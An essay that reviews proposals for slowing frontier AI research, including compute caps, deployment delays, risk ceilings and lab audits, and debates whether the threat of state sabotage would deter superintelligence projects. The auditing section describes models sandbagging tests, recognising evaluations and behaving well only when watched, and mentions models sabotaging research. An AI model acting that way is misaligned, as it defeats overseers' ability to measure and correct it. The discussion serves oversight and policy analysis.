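Some of the safety work would still make models more capable. The group assumes it would advance capabilities as much as another 50,000 chips of capability research, which brings the effective total to 100,000 chips, or 10%. That is equivalent to counting a fifth of the safety work as capability research. If half of it counted, the effective share would be 17.5%.

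### Why progress falls by less than compute

Cutting a lab's research compute by five sixths would not cut its progress by five sixths. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Suppose the lab used 600,000 of its chips for capability research before the order and effectively uses 100,000 afterwards. If its researchers do as much work as before, progress falls to (1/6)^0.45, or about 45% of its earlier speed. A lab with fewer chips drops its least promising experiments first, so its discoveries fall by a smaller proportion than its chips.

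However, AI agents now do some of the labour, and they run on the same chips. If they did all of it, labour would also fall to a sixth, and so would progress. The rule therefore slows a lab more as its research becomes more automated. The exponents are rough estimates, but this pattern holds as long as research needs both ideas and experiments.

The rule also limits capability research to a share of a lab's compute rather than a fixed amount, so a lab that doubles its stock of chips can use twice as many for that research.

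Slowing a lab by a constant share also adds most of the extra time too early. If a lab at full speed would need 12 months to reach one milestone and then, with better AI helping, 2 months to reach the next, halving its speed adds 12 months to the first stretch and only 2 to the second. Extra time would help more in the second stretch, which is more dangerous and when the available AI would be more useful for safety research.

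In November, Larsen and Dean proposed a looser version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). They estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They don't think a year would be enough to make AI safe, and would use the time to set up a more lasting slowdown.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, suggests that slowing capability research may matter less than where the extra compute for safety research comes from. In its model, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces this to 51% without delaying any capability. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by less than one more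 percentage point. This is a problem for a proposal that reserves 70% of compute for customers. But the model limits how long a regulator may delay any capability, so it provides little evidence about a pause of several years, and the benefit depends on how much safety research can achieve with more chips.

### Only older models for AI research

Another approach would let labs train and sell new models but bar them from using any model in their own research until nine months after it finished training. Customers would then get each model before the lab's researchers did, which would reverse the current trend towards powerful models that only staff can use. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or pass its own goals on to its successor.

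The rule affects labs more when progress is fast. If models improve slowly, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as the latest, and the lab loses little. The AI Futures Project hopes this will appeal to people who doubt that AI can rapidly improve itself, since they would expect labs to lose almost nothing under the rule.

A lab could evade the rule by disguising what it uses a new model for. For example, an engineer might ask the model to fix product code that also speeds up training. Auditors would have to read records of what the model did and decide whether it had helped with AI research. Exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety work would be useful, but each would give labs another way to mislabel AI research. The group would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too easy to evade.

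The starting date is another weak point because, as a commenter on the AI Futures Project's proposal noted, it is hard to say when training ends. Labs keep adjusting models after release, so a lab could heavily retrain an old model and still call it old.

State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, introduced in California on 8 December 2026, would combine a waiting period with a cap on research compute from April 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). The waiting period would run from the lab's last change to the model's weights. The bill would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and had trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. That compute threshold is a tenth of the one in California's current law, so the bill would reach labs whose newest models fall outside that law. Lifland and colleagues support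 the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors.

There is a good case for combining a compute cap with a waiting period before deployment. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) argues that a cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect in the long run. A short wait achieves little on its own. Amodei has suggested 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

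### A ceiling on risk

Compute and model age are only stand-ins for danger. The most ambitious proposal would regulate danger directly. Several independent assessors would estimate each lab's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover in the coming period. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every lab, and order each lab to keep its average below a ceiling, such as 1% a month.

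The AI Futures Project illustrates this with three leading labs and a dangerous period of 18 months, which is 54 lab-months in total. If every lab uses its whole allowance each month and the risks are independent, the chance of getting through safely is

0.99^54 ≈ 0.58

The rule would therefore allow a cumulative risk of about 42%. The group chose 1% because it supposes, for illustration, that racing at full speed carries a 75% risk and that the US could reduce this to about 40% while staying ahead of China. These figures are the group's guesses, and it says it is highly uncertain about them.

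The ceiling is very high by the standards of other industries. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits the risk of a catastrophic failure on an aircraft to one in a billion per flight hour. A 1% monthly risk of an accident that could kill everyone is about one in 73,000 per hour, nearly 14,000 times the aviation limit.

A monthly ceiling also doesn't limit total risk. If the same three labs took 36 months instead of 18 and used their full allowance, the cumulative risk would rise to about 66%. To keep the total over 18 months to 10%, the government would have to set the ceiling at about 0.2% a month. Under this rule, a slowdown reduces total risk only if the monthly risk falls enough to outweigh the extra months.

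This approach is attractive because it would let labs lower their risk in whatever way worked best. A lab that caught its model trying to deceive its staff might withdraw the model, pay for more monitoring, or switch to a design that is less efficient but easier to understand. A compute cap would give the lab no particular reason to do any of these.

But a lab could evade the rule by persuading the assessors that its models were safe, which would be hard to disprove. The proposed safeguards are to use more than one assessor and give them employee-level access. Even so, current outside assessments, including METR's, don't quantify the risk. A hostile government could also pressure assessors to punish a lab it disliked, which is harder with a compute cap that applies equally to every lab.

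In August the AI Futures Project thought this would be the best system if a government could run it well. By December it preferred compute caps for the time being. Lifland criticised Amodei for favouring a related approach, in which the government would block the training or release of models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities.

### Checking a lab at home

All four rules rely on embedded auditors. Interviews with staff may help auditors a lot, because a lab would have to keep many engineers quiet to hide a large training run. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews and protection for staff who report violations might be enough to verify a compute split if the penalties were harsh.

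METR's work at Anthropic shows that an outside team can use this kind of access to learn things public tests miss. But a commenter under the AI Futures Project's post observed that a lab could cooperate while the findings had little effect on it, then narrow the access once an audit threatened to stop a training run. Another commenter pointed to bank examiners, who have a legal right to enter and can arrive unannounced.

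Auditors also need records of what every chip has been used for. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every pacing rule depends on these records, including rules that don't mention compute, because a lab can break any of them on unmonitored chips.

The full version of the November proposal (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how this would work:

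1. The lab logs each job with its owner, chips, running time and data, and notes whether the output of any model it runs feeds into training.
2. Reviewers, both AI and human, sort the jobs. Anything that helps capabilities counts as capability research, even if it also helps safety.
3. The lab publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and describes a random sample of about 30 projects that it put in the other category.
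4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

Dean and Larsen worry most about two loopholes: mislabelled jobs and work that a lab does on compute outside the company. They don't think the basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of all compute, the error for the million-chip lab would be 60,000 chips, more than the 50,000 it may use for capability research under the 70% and 25% minimums. The same error would matter much less under a 15% cap.

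Capability tests provide a separate check. If a lab's models keep improving quickly even though its records show little research, either the records are wrong or the limits are too loose. The AI Futures Project suggests tracking progress with an index of many tests, some kept secret so that labs can't train for them.

A lab could respond to a slowdown order by making its models do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025 a team led by Britain's AI Security Institute studied whether this can be detected, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One group trained several models to hide their abilities on certain tests, and a second group couldn't reliably tell them from ordinary models. However, training a sandbagging model on even one correct example of the task restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved ordinary models too, so a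 higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

This supports the AI Futures Project's suggestion that auditors should train models on AI research tasks before measuring them. An auditor can get a better estimate of what a model can do without proving sandbagging, though this may become harder as models get better at recognising tests. Iyer (2026), in *Pacing will look great in most worlds*, cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Iyer worries that a slowdown could appear to be working because models behave well whenever somebody checks.

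### Checks between states

A rival government is harder to check than a company. It can tamper with equipment in its own data centres, interfere with the suppliers and keep inspectors away from particular buildings. An agreement between states would therefore need stronger evidence than a lab's own logs. IFP lists four kinds of technology that could provide it:

| Technology | How it would work | Main difficulty |
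|---|---|---|
| Data-centre meters | Devices record signals such as power use, to infer what kind of job is running | An operator may disguise one job as another |
| Checks built into chips | Protected hardware reports how a chip is used without revealing the data | The owner holds the chip and can attack it |
| Spot checks | An automatic system reruns a small sample of jobs and compares the results | It covers only the jobs that the operator declares |
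| AI inspectors | A trusted AI reads sensitive records, reports whether the operator complied and then loses its memory | Both sides have to trust the AI |

Spot checks already work on a small scale. *TOPLOC*, a January 2025 paper by a team at the company Prime Intellect, describes a method in which a server attaches a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations to its answers. A checker with a copy of the model can rerun the calculation, faster than the original, and compare fingerprints. In the team's tests, the method detected every altered model and prompt without a false alarm. It can confirm that a server ran the model its operator named, but it can't detect an undeclared job on other chips.

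The rest is less advanced. Nvidia sells chips with some protected hardware, but IFP wants sturdier versions and judges that none of the four technologies is mature. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on them. IFP recommends a public-private consortium to build a fully verifiable data centre and run a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for breaking them undetected.

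Without better tools, governments would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. IFP warns that "pacing" could then become a euphemism for pausing. The AI Futures Project expects that an agreement reached without preparation might require each country to switch off most of its AI chips for a time.

Another danger is that, during a long agreement, countries could build up a large stock of chips that they weren't allowed to use for research, then all use them at once if the agreement collapsed. The group proposes making sure that each side could destroy the other's new chips if that happened.

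*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of the group's international plan, argues that such a system would still depend on trust. Governments would have to trust the monitoring hardware, whoever settled disputes, and each other's declarations of how much compute they had at the start. Monitoring can show that a country has broken an agreement, but it can't give a country a reason to stay in one after its leaders or prospects change. This is a fair criticism of anyone who calls verification "trustless", but it does less damage to the case for checks in general. A government that would never rely on a rival's word might still accept a deal if it could detect cheating early enough to respond.

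### Would China catch up?

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that China would take the lead. One commenter told the AI Futures Project that if AI is as dangerous as the group fears, it is even more important for the West to develop it first. Leicht has called it a blunder to stop and then resume from a worse position, but is more open to adjusting the speed of development.

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese labs learn so much from American ones, both by using their algorithms and by training on their models' answers, which is called distillation. If the lead is six months and closing it would take 12, China would be moving at half its present speed without new American models to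 learn from.

The US would lose its lead more gradually by slowing down than by halting. Suppose the US fell to 45% of its present speed, as in the earlier calculation, and China fell to 50%. The US would lose about 0.6 months of its lead per year. That estimate is surely too optimistic, because Chinese labs would still have new American models to copy. The AI Futures Project itself thinks domestic rules could gain a year or so at most.

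The group also argues that racing might not keep China behind. American labs are far from able to stop a determined state from stealing their models, so China could have a superhuman AI soon after the US did. A lab that slowed its research while improving its security might end up with a larger lead. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) makes the same argument and calls a lead that a rival can steal overnight "functionally illusory".

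Parrack thinks compute is the more durable American advantage, with the US leading China by about nine to one. A leading American lab has roughly 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability. The US could therefore give up some of its lead to work on safety and still match China's speed later with a fraction of its own chips.

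Parrack notes that China might pool its compute when American companies can't, which would weaken this argument. At the 3.5-to-1 ratio, four Chinese labs working together would have more compute than the leading American lab. The argument also depends on export controls. Anthropic has described a scenario for 2028 in which the US fails to tighten them and Chinese firms catch up.

Nobody has good evidence on how much Chinese progress depends on American models. *America First*, an essay suggesting that a slowdown in the US alone might slow the whole world, describes its argument as speculative and notes that Chinese labs invented several techniques that American labs now use. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) propose separating what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets through copying, smuggling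 and espionage. A slowdown would look much safer if most Chinese progress came from copying, smuggling and espionage, particularly if the US could also make distillation harder.

The AI Futures Project would have the US speed up again if Chinese dominance seemed close, which would work only if American officials noticed in time. The need to stay ahead also limits what a domestic slowdown can achieve. Iyer quotes Amodei, who sees a strong chance of gaining "at least an extra year or two" if each side slows itself and the US blocks theft and shipments to China. Lifland thinks safety needs far longer than that, so he wants the US to pause quickly and use the time to seek an international agreement.

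### Preparing first, slowing later

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, an IFP report (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), recommends holding off on any limits for now. Under this plan, the government would first identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a lab crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute to serving customers, developing new applications, or making AI and society safer.

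The two groups would therefore move compute to similar places, but under different conditions. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive limits should start no later than when AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members expect between 2027 and 2030. IFP doesn't think the evidence yet justifies carrying out such a plan, and under its version AI might still improve much faster than it does today. IFP intends its 23 recommendations to be worth following even if automated research turns out to be harmless. They include more staff for CAISI, better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, and work on verification.

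They also include measures to extend the American lead, which IFP puts at about eight months. Tighter chip controls could add several months, and stopping distillation another seven, according to an industry estimate. In the best case, the lead might exceed two years, which would give the US much more time to slow down safely. But tighter controls could also make China less willing to sign an agreement.

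IFP's approach avoids slowing a useful technology because of a danger that may never appear. But it leaves the thresholds for CAISI to work out, and IFP asks how long policymakers would have to act if capabilities were growing exponentially. A government that waited for a lab to cross a threshold might have to set up auditors and compute records during an emergency. The AI Futures Project suggests a trial in which labs would immediately reserve 5% to 20% of their compute for published safety research. This would test much of the auditing and record-keeping beforehand at a fairly low cost.

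## Would the threat of sabotage by rival states deter a superintelligence project?

A government may refuse to slow its own labs because it fears a rival, but that rival could try to force it to slow them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. If they are right, no state could safely race to superintelligence, however keen its labs were.

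### Why a rival would interfere

The argument begins with a state that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence. If the rival loses control of the AI, the AI may destroy both countries. If the rival keeps control, it can use the AI to design weapons and cyberattacks that nobody else can resist, perhaps including ways to disable nuclear arsenals. If the first state's leaders put the chance of lost control at 20%, and the chance that a rival in control would subjugate them at 50%, their total risk is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. They would still face a 50% risk if the rival had a perfect safety method, and a 20% risk if the rival were perfectly trustworthy but had no such method.

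Promises are unlikely to reassure rival states. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a state with overwhelming power could break its earlier promises because the usual international pressure would no longer work on it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reverse the roles in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they imagine Beijing pulling ahead of American labs and nearing AI that can improve itself. It's hard to believe that Washington would do nothing in that situation.

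Frontier projects are also vulnerable to sabotage. They need billions of dollars' worth of chips in data centres so large and hot that a state can't easily put them underground. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds that security at most labs is lax and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Better protection would take time and money that a lab would rather spend on getting ahead.

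Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default because rivals already have the means to attack and would have a strong motive, so no treaty is needed to create it. They also think governments should preserve it, but this is a separate claim. Someone could agree that states will sabotage each other's projects and still think sabotage is a terrible way to manage the technology.

There is little public sign of MAIM so far. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the US nor China seems to be thinking this way. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most Chinese experts reportedly see a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Successful covert sabotage might never become public, and perhaps no project has come close enough to superintelligence to provoke any.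 But calling MAIM the "default" is then an untested prediction about a future crisis.

### The escalation ladder

Under MAIM, a state would start with espionage and could escalate through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on AI facilities to a wider conflict beyond AI. By starting with milder steps, the attacker can show that it is serious, give its rival a chance to back down, and find out whether those steps are enough.

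Hendrycks and colleagues propose three kinds of measure to keep this from getting out of hand:

- **Remote siting.** States build large AI data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people and look less like the start of a war.
- **Communication.** Governments tell each other which projects they would find intolerable and how they might respond.
- **Inspection.** States check each other's data centres, with help from AI that can protect commercial secrets, and so depend less on spies.

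MAIM also requires projects to stay vulnerable to sabotage. Delaney says anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race might want labs to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what they are doing and disrupt it without using missiles. This conflicts with other safety measures. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run partly to make its model weights harder to steal, and it would be difficult to leave a lab open to Chinese sabotage without also leaving it open to Chinese theft. A commenter who defended the theory replied that theft is arguably sabotage too, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. But theft also puts a dangerous model in more hands.

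### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. MAD works through retaliation, so a state responds only if its rival fires its warheads, however many the rival owns. Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival has the dangerous system.

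MAIM also relies mainly on denial, since the attacks are supposed to make the project fail. Only the highest level of escalation, where the conflict spreads beyond AI, is a threat of punishment.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD effective and find that MAIM clearly lacks four. There is no unmistakable event like a missile launch, a rival may not see the danger coming, it may be hard to tell who was responsible for an attack, and governments don't yet share an understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: whether a state could still retaliate after an AI attack, whether its response would work, and whether it could keep control of the AI itself.

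Hendrycks and Khoja reply that several of these features don't matter for MAIM. A state that disrupts a project early doesn't need forces that can survive an attack, and sabotage can stop a training run even if nobody knows who did it. This part of the reply succeeds, but it means that the main reason for thinking MAD was stable doesn't apply to MAIM. MAIM relies entirely on striking first, and Mazarr argues that the Cold War didn't become open war because neither side could gain by doing that.

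### Seven conditions for deterrence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to superintelligence, tested the theory against general conditions for successful deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025). MIRI thinks Hendrycks and colleagues are right that states won't remain passive, but it finds problems with meeting every condition.

| Condition | MIRI's assessment | Main reason |
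|---|---|---|
| The rival can't do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line | Doubtful | Ordinary progress in programming also brings AI closer to doing AI research |
| The threatening state can monitor the line | Fails | Even developers struggle to predict what a model will be able to do |
| It can communicate the line clearly | Fails | AI takes over research gradually |
| It has a credible ability to act | Doubtful | Attacks would probably delay a project without ending it |
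| It has a credible will to act | Doubtful | Open attacks could start a war, though a ladder helps to show resolve |
| The threat outweighs the gain | Probably fails | The prize may be permanent dominance |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Uncertain | Leaders dislike risk, but fear of losing may push them into it |

The first difficulty is deciding where to draw the red line that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks suggests an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs carry out AI research without human help. This is a sensible place for the line because automated research is the most likely way for a small lead to become a huge one. But it comes very late, and MIRI worries about the short "breakout time" a project would need to get from permitted activity to the forbidden capability.

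Hendrycks and Khoja attribute a version of this objection to David Abecassis, who argues that a recursion could reach superintelligence in days or weeks. They answer that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave plenty of time to respond. But even a six-month recursion could leave little time. If spies need three months to discover it and leaders need another month to agree on what it means, two months remain for every step from covert sabotage upwards. Secret weapons programmes have usually taken far longer than three months to find. Escalating gradually is safer, but a short recursion gives a state a reason to skip steps.

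Slow progress would also weaken deterrence, because a rival that can keep up or steal the latest model has no reason to attack. Delaney thinks the theory works best when AI improves fast enough to threaten the balance of power but slowly enough for others to notice.

A state could also approach the line in small steps, which deterrence theorists call salami slicing. If AI does 50% of a lab's research this month, 55% the next and 60% the month after, no single step seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply, with good reason, that vague lines can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives the similar example of Russia, which doesn't know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft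 and is probably more cautious as a result.

So deterrence doesn't need a precise line, contrary to what critics say. But a state gives up almost nothing by leaving another country's power grid alone, while the leading labs are already trying to automate research and would lose money and fall behind competitors if they stayed well clear of a vague limit. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as empty as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) wouldn't work. They expect governments to clarify the limits through regular talks or, if talks fail, through the first acts of sabotage.

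### Inspections and earlier red lines

Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state can use the threat of an attack to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular. For the threat to work, the state must be able to tell when a red line has been crossed, but it can't monitor automated research inside a foreign lab without the inspections it is trying to obtain. The state could instead threaten to attack other targets, such as harmless AI projects or property unrelated to AI. MIRI says this appears to be unprecedented and notes that states have good reasons to resist blackmail.

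Deterrence can begin with crude information. A state can see a very large data centre from space and demand to know what is happening inside. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to start with spying and sabotage and develop into agreed verification. But Jason Ross Arnold objects in AI Frontiers that a state could miss a real breakthrough or sabotage an innocent project. His objection applies most strongly in this early period.

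MIRI would set the red line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are much easier to detect than an algorithm and easier to stop, and the long interval between building a data centre and having a dangerous model leaves time to correct a mistake or negotiate. This approach would also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

Another difficulty with this proposal is that the US and China have already built the chip supply and many of the data centres. The demand would therefore be compellence, because each would have to give up or restrict something it already has. The line would also have to move as methods improve. Still, this is the more workable version of the theory. Hendrycks and Khoja partly accept the point, saying that inspections could support earlier lines with wider safety margins if a recursion proves too close to superintelligence.

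### Would losing the project be enough?

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined rival. They argue that the rival would lose its AI programme whether it stopped voluntarily or was attacked, so it may as well carry on. Abecassis similarly objects that an attack would do too little damage to deter a state set on winning.

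RAND has modelled the decision to speed up as a trade-off between the advantage of being first and the risks. A much simpler calculation shows what sabotage adds. Let *V* be the value of winning the race, *K* the cost of trying and *s* the chance that sabotage stops the project. Trying is worth

(1 − s) × V − K

If *V* is 100, *K* is 5 and stopping is worth nothing, sabotage has to work more than 95% of the time to deter the state. Few people would expect an attack nobody has tried to be that reliable. But suppose the rival offers to stop as well, and a world in which neither side dominates is worth 40 to the state. Sabotage then only has to work more than 55% of the time to deter it.

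The RAND objection is therefore strong against threats alone but much weaker against threats combined with a deal. Delaney thinks a deal is plausible, because if China were frightened enough to attack American data centres, it would probably also accept limits on its own data centres. If China kept racing while sabotaging the US, the US would be more likely to escalate.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue instead that threats are useful even against a state that won't stop. Such a state has to spend money protecting its project, may choose less dangerous research methods, and reveals its intentions by ignoring warnings. The added expense is a real but fairly small benefit. The change in methods is more valuable, if the other side can tell which methods the state is using. The revealed intentions are less reassuring, since they prepare the way for what Hendrycks and Khoja call "sober next steps", presumably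 a more serious attack.

MIRI also doubts that an attack would stop a project. Developers watch training runs closely, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved version. In the superintelligence war games MIRI has seen, the US and China often sabotage each other, and both carry on more slowly. Even physical strikes didn't halt development in any of these games, though MIRI admits the sample is limited.

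A delay can still matter. An attack that delayed American labs by six months might remove most or all of their lead over China. China would then have prevented American dominance without preventing superintelligence. But if China's main fear is that somebody will lose control of an AI, six months won't help much unless both sides use the time to make AI safer.

### Deterring the saboteur

The target of sabotage can threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration, in its 2018 review of nuclear policy, raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore have to risk nuclear war to disrupt an American lab, and a missile strike on an American data centre would be even more dangerous.

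Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 30% chance of American domination and that an attack would reduce it to 10%. If they count domination as a loss of 100, the attack reduces their expected loss by 20. If it also brings a 5% chance of a nuclear war that is five times as bad, it adds an expected loss of 0.05 × 500 = 25, and they hold back. At a 3% chance of war, the added loss is 15, and they attack. Nobody can estimate the risk of nuclear war to within two percentage points, so neither government could be confident about what the other would do.

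Hendrycks and Khoja don't really solve this problem. Their example of the American generals shows that a vague threat can deter an attack on American infrastructure, which is what China would be considering. Their argument is stronger for low-level covert operations, since states already carry out cyberattacks on each other without going to war. But those operations are also the least likely to stop a well-funded project.

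Wildeford and Delaney also question whether leaders would recognise the danger in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence services and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare attacks. This shows that a president would probably have options ready, but not that he would order an attack on a civilian company because of analysts' theory about superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja also respond to the objection that such an attack would break every norm, noting that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. That's true, but norms would have to change before the crisis, which might be only a few years away.

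### Would the threat make war more likely?

Mazarr and his colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near paranoia and may start a war over a misunderstanding. They also doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could prevent the attack, which is a reason to hurry.

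Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments even if no one had proposed MAIM, and that talks, inspections and a known escalation ladder should make a panicked attack less likely. This is persuasive if states will consider sabotage anyway, because they are then better off discussing it beforehand. But the argument depends on the claim that sabotage is the default. If Mazarr is right that neither government is thinking about it, an official policy of threatening AI projects would create some of the danger it was meant to manage.

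Proponents of sabotage threats are less convincing when they answer the complaint that such threats are "unilateral and coercive". They say the state seeking dominance is the aggressor and the saboteur is acting in self-defence. A Chinese general might accept this about an American project, but few Americans would accept it about a Chinese attack on a commercial AI company. Deterrence depends on how the target sees the threat, so even a justified threat may not prevent a war.

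Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, reverses most of MAIM. The US and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the US would keep up with AI progress, gather better intelligence, and disperse and protect its data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry and better defences against new weapons, without trying to restrict the pace of progress. A well-protected project is harder to deter by sabotage, so anyone who hopes that foreign threats will slow the labs has to choose between MAIM and this kind of resilience.

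Mazarr's argument assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small, uneven steps and that no country will suddenly become unbeatable. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic in 2026 makes this assumption less reliable, although a doubled pace on some tasks is still far from a sudden leap.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney breaks the theory into three claims, using the US as the leader and China as the possible saboteur, and gives each a rough probability:

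1. China will expect to lose almost all its power if the US alone develops superintelligence (70%).
2. If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
3. If it does, the US will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

He puts the first at only 70% partly because many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. The logic of the second seems strong to him, but he thinks leaders would find it hard to order such attacks unless a war over Taiwan had already started. On the third, he expects that a determined China could do real damage without nuclear weapons and that Americans would very much want to avoid a major war.

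Multiplying the three gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that these threats and attacks slow AI development by at least six months. Changing one input at a time moves the result a good deal:

| Change | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |
| China is certain to expect a loss of power | 1 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 36% |
| China is certain to carry out damaging attacks | 0.7 × 1 × 0.6 | 42% |
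| China is half as likely to do so | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 13% |
| The US is half as likely to back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 | 13% |

Even if any one of the claims were certain, their combined probability would be below 50%. Delaney acknowledges that the probabilities aren't independent, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the US to fight back. If the chance that the US backs down fell to 0.3 and this reduced the chance of an attack to 0.4, the combined probability would be only about 8%.

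The 25% is also a little hard to interpret. The second claim already includes a six-month delay, so the first two give a 42% chance of a delay caused by attacks. The third adds that the US then gives in. The calculation also leaves out the best outcome for the theory, in which the US expects an attack and so never races. China would then have no reason to attack, so the second claim would be false even though deterrence had worked. The estimate is best read as one informed person's judgement that MAIM is possible but unlikely to be enough.

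### How the threat would reach a private lab

The threat would have to work mainly through the lab's own government, because the government, not the lab, decides whether to risk a war with China. That government could order a slowdown, but it could also guard the lab with soldiers or help it continue in secret. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy of the last kind, in which the US hides and protects its projects and commits to massive retaliation. Giving in to China would look weak, so a president who wanted to slow down might prefer to cite American safety concerns. MIRI adds that a government may leave its companies alone because it fears spoiling their chance of winning.

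The threat of attack can affect a lab more directly through insurance, the choice of sites and security costs. The 2026 war between Iran and the US and Israel gave the first real evidence of this. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was damaged. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power (Fortune, 2026) and gave customers about $150 million in credits (Moneywise, *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers*).

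On 3 April an officer of Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened the "complete and utter annihilation" of OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate site in Abu Dhabi if the US attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure (The Next Web, *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). According to Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026), the earlier strikes made this more than rhetoric.

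Iran hit the data centres to put pressure on the US and its Gulf allies during a war that had already begun, not to slow AI. But the episode makes it harder to dismiss attacks on data centres as unthinkable. It also supports RAND's concern about poor intelligence, since RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the buildings it hit were being used for military work.

Hoffman (2026), in *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*, reports that the price of $100 million of cover against war and terrorism rose from $250,000 to $5 million a year. The most cover a developer could buy for one data centre fell from about $3 billion to $100 million. At the earlier rate, the owner of a $1 billion site could have insured all of it for roughly $2.5 million a year. By April, the owner would have paid $5 million a year to insure a tenth of it and left the other $900 million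 uninsured, which lenders tend to dislike.

The London developer Pure Data Centre Group paused all its investments in the Middle East after an attack damaged one of its sites, according to Developments Today's *Physical risk is intruding on the AI infrastructure boom*. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. But investors quoted in Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) expected businesses to stay in the Gulf and spread their data over more places, which would benefit Europe. DW reported that Abu Dhabi was still developing Stargate.

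The attacks therefore seem to have affected where companies build more than how much. A threat to data centres in Texas or Virginia would be harder to avoid, because so much of the industry is in the United States. A lab also can't move a frontier training run as easily as a bank can move its payment system, because the run would need another huge cluster of idle chips.

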